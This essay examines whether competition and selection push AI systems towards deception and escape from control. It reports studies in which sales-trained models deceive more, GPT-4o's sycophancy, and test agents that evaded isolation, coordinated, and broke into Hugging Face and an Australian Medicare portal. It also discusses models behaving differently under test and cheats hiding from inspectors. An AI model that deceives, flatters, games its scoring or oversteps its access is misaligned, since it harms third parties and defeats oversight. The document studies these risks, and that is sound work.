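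Across 320,065 recorded cases of one model being derived from another, the child model's licence differed from its parent's 15% of the time. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes ran in the same direction, from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive and "copyleft" ones. Copyleft licences generally require people to share derivatives on the same terms. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids some uses, such as generating pornography. The two licences that most often replaced it were standard ones with no such conditions.

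Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. They may be right, but the data also fit another explanation, which is that some developers accepted whatever licence their software filled in. Documentation also shrank, to about half the parent's length on average, and about 30% of derivative models had documents containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Software that fills in documentation could also make sibling models look more alike than they are.

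In the Price equation, this drift counts as modification, because the study compares each child model with its own parent, and a person or a program set the child's licence. Selection would mean that permissively licensed models attracted more descendants, which the licence figures do not measure. The study therefore shows inheritance and directed change on a very large scale, and selection is a plausible but unmeasured cause.

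The data also cover only links that developers chose to log, and they describe licence labels, so we can learn little from them about how the models behave. Changing a label does not cancel the original terms. Still, about one child model in seven had a different licence from its parent, which should worry anyone who hopes that a developer's conditions will be passed on to models derived from the original.

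### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested market pressure more directly. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty readers with different biographies, each of whom read both versions and chose one.

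They used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model on the winner. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought of each message. They then had the models write about 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged before training and after text feedback.

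| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

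The flagged share rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. It fell only for disinformation in Llama's posts. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail not in the product description.

The paper's abstract pairs percentages that match results from different training methods or different models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure matches Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure matches Llama after text feedback. Deception rose by 5.7% under rejection fine-tuning. For elections, the gain in votes matches Llama's results, and the rises in disinformation and populism match Qwen's.

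These increases are also relative, so Llama's 14% is a rise from about 23 flagged pitches to 27. When El and Zou ran the checker three times on the untrained model's pitches, it flagged 18 once and 26 twice, so a difference of four could easily be noise. The evidence for an increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is much stronger, because the count rose from about 17 posts to 49 and hardly varied between runs of the checker.

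They then repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and similar facts, without biographies. The trained models again beat the untrained ones. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. This may be the paper's most useful result for a regulator, because it means the harm depended on the audience as well as on the competition.

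El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Success with simulated customers therefore carried over to human ones, but this doesn't show that people liked the false claims, because the pitches also differed in other ways. Nor did participants buy the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim, such as one about what a watch case was made of, and respond as real customers can by returning the product, leaving a bad review or suing.

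In the study, discarding the losing message is selection, but the researchers were also deliberately optimising for sales. A company that did the same could add a check for false claims before training on the winning message. OpenAI's fine-tuning service already blocks some of this training. It rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, but they found no comparable block on the sales or social media tasks.

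Studies from 2026 tested similar ideas with different set-ups and got mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. One Qwen model that was allowed to deceive went from winning 12% of bids to 56%, and it also made more false claims.

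They describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment cannot show this, because each agent revised its own instructions only once and there was no population in which deceivers could multiply. The agents also had little room to become more deceptive. In single-round bidding, they already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions without any permission to lie. The client, GPT-4o, judged bids only on what the agents claimed, so a lie had no consequences after an agent won the contract. In multi-round bidding, agents with explicit permission to lie told more lies but won no more often than those without it.

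*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) covers bargaining between AI agents, some of which the researchers had trained to maximise their own payoff. Agents that got higher payoffs also tended to deceive more, although nobody rewarded deception. Their language stayed bland, and the deception was in their offers. Another language model could detect it with a routine check, and a trait that is easy to detect is easier to reduce.

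*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The deception rate moved two points in one direction when the researchers trained for business success, and two points in the other when they trained for honesty. Fine-tuning towards honest outcomes did reduce how often the model lied. Fifty steps is a short run, so the study is weak evidence that pressure towards business success is harmless. It is better evidence that developers can train models to lie less.

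These experiments make it likely that training for competitive success can increase deception, but unlikely that it always does. They are far from establishing Hendrycks's forecast of selfish AI.

### GPT-4o

In April 2025, something like the flattery example happened to a product that millions of people used. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

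The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later, fuller explanation, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

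Training on the ratings was optimisation, and choosing the update over the old version after the A/B test was selection. Both pushed the model in the same direction because both relied on what users liked in the short term. OpenAI's managers could still have stopped the update. They weighed the testers' doubts against the numbers and launched it, which the company itself called "the wrong call". Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when the A/B results look good.

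This is one case, reported by the company responsible. OpenAI gave no figures for how much more the new version flattered users, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The case's advantage over the experiments is that the users were real. It also shows how quickly a company can correct a problem once somebody notices it, at least when the company runs the model on its own servers. A public regulator that learned of the problem on the Sunday would have found it difficult to meet before OpenAI fixed it.

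OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users, some of whom had become attached to the model, objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that these users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

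In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT anyway but kept it available to software developers. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of the model's appeal because OpenAI had decided who could use it.

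User preference brought a model back for about six months, and OpenAI's engineers built some of what people liked about it into later models. GPT-5.1, one of the models that this feedback shaped, did not last long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that it left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. A trait can therefore outlast the models that have it, and a regulator that focused on removing particular models could miss it.

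But the users could not keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT once OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. If OpenAI had published the model's parameters, the campaigners could have run copies themselves, and OpenAI could not have ended the model's use.

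## Breeding or uncontrolled evolution: who decides which AI systems are copied

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it controlled the copies. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about how long developers will keep such control and how much protection it gives. Most of the argument since 2023 responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

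### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks begins with how companies will use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. As agents get cheaper and better, a company that gives them more work outcompetes one that keeps paying people. Staff check the agents' work at first, but after months without finding a mistake they check less, because checking costs money. The company then gives its agents vaguer goals and more power, such as access to bank accounts or the right to hire and fire.

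Companies also set different limits on their AI agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better because it can do everything the first can and more. Rivals then copy it. Armed forces are under even greater pressure. In his example, leaders at war accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because they are sure they would otherwise lose the war.

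Over many rounds, he argues, this favours agents that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off. If one system is easy to deactivate and a company relies on another for its daily operations, the second will probably last longer, even if nobody planned it. He doesn't expect evolution to make AI kind to people either. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs.

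Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition is very broad: he counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, and by that standard a combine harvester is selfish too. Selfishness of this kind will be common, but it is little evidence about whether AI systems will try to take power.

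The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn of AI catastrophe to produce a formal model. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation, which describe how selection works but not how strong it will be. Even a crude model helps show what the argument depends on.

Suppose cheating agents earn more, so people copy them 5% more often than honest ones in each round. Inspectors catch and delete a share *p* of the cheats per round. The ratio of cheats to honest agents is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − *p*) each round, so cheating dies out if inspectors catch more than about 5% of the cheats. But if a few cheats hide so well that inspectors catch only 1% of them per round, their ratio to honest agents grows by about 4% per round. If they start at one for every thousand honest agents, they will be as numerous as honest agents after about 180 rounds.

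At five rounds a year, the rate at which OpenAI updated GPT-4o, that would take 36 years. If agents copied themselves every hour, it would take just over a week. The model's numbers are invented, and it underestimates inspectors by assuming that they never improve. But it shows that control over copying matters because whoever has it sets the length of a round, and therefore how long people have to notice the problem.

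### Dogs, cats and AI

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection halfway through. He starts with Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, but his conclusions about selfishness come from what blind selection has produced in the wild.

They place AI between those two cases using "Darwinian spaces", an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. An evolving population is rated on several scales, rather than by whether natural selection applies. The scales include how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly success changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. In a typical wild population, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small, random ways. AI developers borrow freely from rivals and deliberately make large changes because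 they have some idea of what will work.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important scale. Foresight can guide which variants arise and which ones people copy, and they think guiding the copying matters more. Dog breeders never controlled mutations, but they produced meek, obedient breeds by choosing which dogs to mate, and people often killed dogs that attacked humans. The other scales are less reassuring. For example, borrowing between lineages makes a population less typical of Darwinian evolution, but bacteria also swap genes this way, which helps them spread antibiotic resistance.

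Domestication, in this sense, means that people control reproduction, which does not guarantee that the result is safe. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for how well they killed would also be domesticating them. Control can be partial. Biologists often describe house cats as incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates.

Hendrycks anticipates this objection and rejects the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He argues that the people nominally in charge choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may differ from what they would ideally want. On that view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. He is right that competition limits their choices, but the distinction is still worth keeping. A government can change which dogs are worth breeding by banning dog fighting, but it has no similar way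 to change which traits help animals survive on a savannah. Boudry and Friederich add that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition.

A harder problem for them is an agent that works out what its breeders want and hides its selfishness. They reply that this is circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This reply is weak, because selection never explains where a trait first comes from. In biology it comes from a mutation, and in AI it could come from an accident of training. Their better reply is that, for this to count as Darwinian evolution, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. That is possible, but much more likely if a generation lasts an hour than if it lasts several months.

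### How breeding could turn into an ecosystem

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution, but they doubt that AI will keep to breeding, the safer of the two. They are concerned about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Such systems could be dangerous without being smarter than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

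Müller and colleagues take some of their examples from existing software. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a sealed environment. Parasites appeared, then parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. It also improves its own ability to write code. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving towards an ecosystem.

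Boudry rightly answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. But choosing the tests keeps the process under human control only if somebody also looks for traits the tests don't measure. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, people chose the reward, and the models still learned to follow wrong hints.

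Publishing a model's parameters loosens control further. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, say that when users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify a model, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters.

Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different tastes should select for different traits in AI. But in Laufer and colleagues' family trees of AI models, independent developers' changes mostly went in the same direction. Those changes were to licences and documentation, which are very different from deception, but they suggest that independent developers can converge. If most platforms make money from attention, they may mostly favour systems that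 hold it, even if their tastes differ in other ways.

He also compares AI built for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He says the harm comes from people pursuing profit, so calling the product "selfish" adds nothing. This matters to regulators because a tobacco company is easy to identify. It helps them less when the breeders are thousands of anonymous people with copies of the same model.

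Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour those best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make escaped systems very hard to eliminate. The comparison applies much less to a model on its developer's own servers, because the developer can retrain or delete every copy it holds, including copies that no test has flagged. Resistance becomes a serious problem when copies beyond the developer's reach keep reproducing, so the analogy is mainly a reason to stop AI systems from escaping, and a weaker reason to expect breeding to fail.

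### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent a shorter version of his criticism to the journal that had published the paper, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. Boudry then answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?* The exchange was fairly friendly, and in places the two sides were talking about different dangers.

Müller and colleagues worry that tests of outward behaviour will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that relying on such tests is "not without risk" but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

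Dogs are a poor comparison here, partly because a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, while a single AI model could have 100 million conversations a day. If the model did something dangerous in one conversation in a million, it would do so about 100 times a day, but a test of 10,000 conversations would miss it 99% of the time. Dogs also don't know when a breeder is assessing them, whereas an AI system that could recognise a test might behave differently during it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and the equivalent for AI is to monitor systems in ordinary use.

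They also disagreed about whether usefulness and controllability conflict. Farmers selected cows for milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. Müller and colleagues expect developers to select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. The NESS (2026) makes the related point that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which far outplay any human but are no harder to control than before. He thinks greater ability does not bring a desire to escape.

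Boudry is right that ability and desire are separate, but chess is too easy an example because a better chess program is better only at chess. Improving a programming agent also makes it better at finding flaws in the software that confines it, whatever its goals are. So selection for general ability makes a mistake more harmful, even if it doesn't make an attempt to escape more likely.

The argument about deception was partly about what the word means. For Boudry, deception in biology means sending false information for the deceiver's own benefit. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. He says a language model does not benefit in this way, because once it is in use "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". In his view, it produces deceptive text because it learned from text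 that people wrote. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it comes from, and that the systems could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce.

GPT-4o was subject to the kind of feedback loop that Boudry says is missing, because its future use depended partly on how it treated people after its release. Users who liked its manner got OpenAI to bring it back, and their feedback shaped later models. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had goals, and people made every decision along the way. But the loop would have worked the same way if users had liked a comforting falsehood. A regulator can measure how often a model tells users false things that keep them coming back without settling whether it "really" deceives.

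Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Müller and colleagues went further, arguing that because society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

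Boudry objects that caution also harms people. He blames the precautionary principle for opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning coal and gas, and for the decision of Denmark and other countries to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. He allows for a narrower principle for catastrophes, which he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

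The Rio wording avoids part of this objection because it covers only cost-effective measures. The stronger version has no such limit, so a bad enough imagined outcome could justify almost any cost. How much this matters depends on the measure. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, would place little burden on legitimate businesses because few of them need such agents. The complete, centralised control over AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend would be far more burdensome, since it is hard to see how anyone could still publish a model's parameters.

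### How near the danger is

Researchers have reported that AI systems can copy themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but they say it makes an ecosystem possible. To evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on, succeed or fail because of those differences, and find and keep computing power.

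Boudry thinks that drives such as self-preservation will appear only if someone programs them in or after very long periods of blind selection. In one essay he writes of thousands of generations and in the other of millions. At one generation an hour, 5,000 generations would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years. He offers no evidence for either figure, and his opponents offer no estimate. Evolution may also take fewer generations in AI than in biology, because a system that understands its own code could make useful changes on purpose and pass them on.

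In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents complicated Boudry's position by breaking out of a test environment and attacking Hugging Face. A reader of his second essay cited this as evidence of self-preservation and replication. But in August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, out of some 1,200, seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

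That fits domestication better than wild evolution, because the agents were pursuing a goal that came from their breeders. But it also counts against equating domestication with control. Boudry quotes a prediction that even a superintelligent AI would just sit and wait for instructions. These agents were less capable than a superintelligent AI, and they attacked another company without needing a survival instinct.

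If self-copying systems did escape and evolve, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with "docile" AI on the defenders' side. He notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than he suggests. His joint paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they don't mutate, so we can learn little from decades of experience with them about replicators that do. He also mentions in a footnote that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he thinks escaped AI is a different case because it would face well-behaved AI, whereas those animals were no match for people. His optimism therefore depends on developers keeping the well-behaved systems at least roughly as capable as the escaped ones.

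### Parts or whole systems

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that selection will produce selfish AI, even under heavy competition. His reason, as quoted by Boudry, is that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures (the basic layouts of models) and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler also points out that an AI "system" is often dozens of specialised models that start up for a task and then stop, with no lasting entity to preserve.

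Genes are also parts, and selection on them has produced whole animals that fight to stay alive. But the genes in a rabbit mostly share one fate. If a fox catches the rabbit before it breeds, none of them reaches the next generation through that rabbit, so genes that make rabbits run away spread. The parts of an AI product don't share a fate like this. If a bank shuts down a customer service agent, the underlying model still runs in a thousand other products, and developers still use the training method. Helping that agent resist shutdown would therefore do little to get any of its parts copied. This is a good reason to expect less self-preservation from AI than from animals.

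Drexler's argument depends on how companies build their products, which can change. An agent that runs for months, rewrites its own instructions and accumulates memories is more like an animal than a temporary collection of models is. If a company copied the whole package when an agent did well and deleted it when the agent did badly, the parts would begin to survive or disappear together. Rana and Singh propose a risk assessment that checks for such packages. Drexler's argument also doesn't rule out harmful traits that help a single part spread. For example, a tendency to flatter can be encoded in a model's parameters and help the model succeed in every product that uses it.

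### When AI does the breeding

In their paper, Boudry and Friederich reassure readers that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. The same is true of today's models in the sense they meant, since no model competes and reproduces in the wild. But AI now does part of the work of making its successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. That figure is only a rough guide, because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

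Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems that improve themselves. They argue that such systems would plan their own development, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This is probably correct, but it doesn't address whether people would still do the selecting. Their case for domestication requires both that the selector has foresight and that the selector is human. Both are true of dog breeding, and dogs became docile because people chose which ones to breed. If AI systems choose which AI systems are copied, they may have foresight, but people will no longer be making the choice. An AI breeder with excellent foresight and slightly wrong criteria could produce unwanted traits faster than blind evolution would. Hendrycks is more convincing on this point. He warns that if AI systems run the development of new ones, people will have less influence over how the new systems behave.

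Anthropic's figure doesn't show that this has happened. Leading a research project means proposing and testing changes, which mainly affects what variants there are. People can still decide what to train for, which results to accept and which model to release, and Boudry and Friederich themselves think this kind of selection matters most. People who delegate part of the research still control selection, provided they check the results.

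However, the owner may stop looking, since Hendrycks's point that staff check less after months without a mistake applies to AI developers as much as to their customers. And if the same family of models proposes a change, tests it and rates the result, a fault they share could go unnoticed at every stage. It would be useful to know how often people reject the AI's proposals, and how often a later problem shows that they should have rejected one they accepted. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the AI's work is excellent or that nobody is really reviewing it. Checking a random sample in detail would help to tell which.

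### What would settle the dispute

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all accept that AI systems reproducing and competing without supervision would be dangerous. They disagree about whether market competition already amounts to that, and about how well human breeders will keep control over which systems are copied. Waiting to see whether AI systems start evolving outside human control would settle the disagreement, but the harm they all fear would already have begun.

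An earlier test would be to compare successive generations of models while people still control them. Boudry expects deception and resistance to oversight to become rarer, because developers retrain models that show them. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment (how well AI does what people intend) and that models score better on alignment tests over time. Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues, would expect selection for ability to work against this trend.

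Test scores will improve whether developers are breeding out deception or breeding models that recognise tests, so better scores are not enough to tell which is happening. The two explanations predict different behaviour outside the tests. If Boudry is right, bad behaviour in ordinary use should fall about as fast as it does in tests. If his critics are right, it should fall more slowly or even rise, and the gap between tests and ordinary use should widen as models become more capable. Measuring this would take records of what models do in real use, most of which developers hold. The records would need to cover several generations of models from several developers and use the same definition of bad behaviour throughout.

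## The case that AI stays a tool of the organisations that run it

However selection shapes an AI model, someone still has to install it, pay for the computers and give it access to other systems. Some scholars of computing, law and economics base their analysis on those decisions instead of evolutionary theory. They see AI systems as tools that belong to organisations, and think the law should treat those organisations like the owners of any other powerful equipment.

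### Controlling AI through permissions

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the fullest recent version of this case. It describes current AI as a normal technology, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends treating it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean that AI will matter little.

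Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages in their prediction. Researchers invent better methods, companies build products with them, and people adopt the products and rearrange their work. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". One of the essay's examples is a system that American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such fields to take decades, partly because mistakes there do so much harm. That would ease Collingridge's dilemma, since a regulator would have longer to find a problem before everyone depended on the product.

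Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give it. A company might let an AI agent prepare payments to suppliers but require a clerk to approve any above €500. If the agent misreads an invoice and prepares a payment of €40,000, the clerk can reject it without knowing how the agent works. Other industries already use similar methods, such as giving a system only the access its task needs, keeping logs, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail early.

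In September 2025 they added a companion guide, which stresses that there are many steps between a model becoming more capable and society feeling the effects. Critics mostly dispute the part about control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

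Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence, but that does not mean they oppose regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### Who answers for a machine

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, reached a similar position much earlier and for a different reason. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that robots should carry no legal or moral responsibility because people own them completely and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots learn. She worries that calling a machine a responsible agent lets the people who made it escape blame.

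In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in law. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that companies could use this status to shield themselves from liability. For example, a haulage firm could register each driverless lorry as a legal person with €10,000 in the bank. If a lorry then caused €2 million of damage, the firm could argue that the lorry alone was liable, leaving the victims with at most €10,000.

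In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

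This is the legal form of the tool view, in which duties attach to people and companies whatever the machine does. They are not liable for everything, and defendants in California, for instance, can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that technology has no fixed path and that its direction depends on which people have the power to choose it. When a clergyman built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds in 1191, the local abbot made him take it down because it threatened the abbot's own mills. More recently, subsidies and public pressure redirected research towards renewable energy, which became much cheaper.

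Acemoglu and Johnson's version of the tool view is less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor's. If a few executives choose AI's direction, Lee is wrong that nobody steers it, but everyone else may find it just as hard to influence. Acemoglu and Johnson propose giving other groups, such as workers, enough power to affect the choice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how far organisations control the agents they run. One of them, the attack on Hugging Face, began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised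 message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own.

Several human decisions made this possible. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers and did not use its software for monitoring agents' written reasoning during these tests. It also kept setting tasks that may have been impossible, and such tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who handled it did not know about the message board. Staff repaired the system, and the tests resumed.

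Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was at its height. Activity had dropped by 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack was not producing useful results, according to the METR report mentioned earlier, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were still active inside its network, and the company began shutting the tests down that day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for the credentials its agents had used to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

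The effort was also pointless, since the agents already had answers that would have passed. They kept attacking because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring software would check how they got those answers.

OpenAI answered for the incident by publishing a report, isolating the main model involved and pausing some training. It also let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days. They read over a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover how the company handled the incident. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes largely from the company itself.

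### The Medicare portal

In an internal test about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked another agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Like the agents in the July tests, it lacked the usual safeguards.

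It accessed non-public files. These included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor.

OpenAI found the break-in almost eight weeks later, while searching its records for misbehaviour by its agents, and took another month to report it. It wrote to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The table counts the days from each break-in, using American dates. The discovery date for Medicare comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

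| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July (8 days) | 11 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July (10 days) | 10 September (84 days) |

Nobody stopped the agent in June, because nobody knew what it was doing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not sent its email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and conceded that its response "was not good enough".

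OpenAI apologised, but in November it was unclear whether anyone had broken the law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing the access is unauthorised. This offence is hard to apply when the company's staff intended only to test an agent. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

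### Three meanings of "under human direction"

People who say that AI works under human direction may mean that people gave it the task, could have foreseen what it would do, or could have stopped it. The two incidents show why it helps to distinguish these claims.

OpenAI's staff gave the agents their tasks in both cases, but neither task included breaking into another organisation's computers. In July, the agents also began to direct each other, so much of what they did followed instructions that no person had written. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had received work that originated with it. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO".

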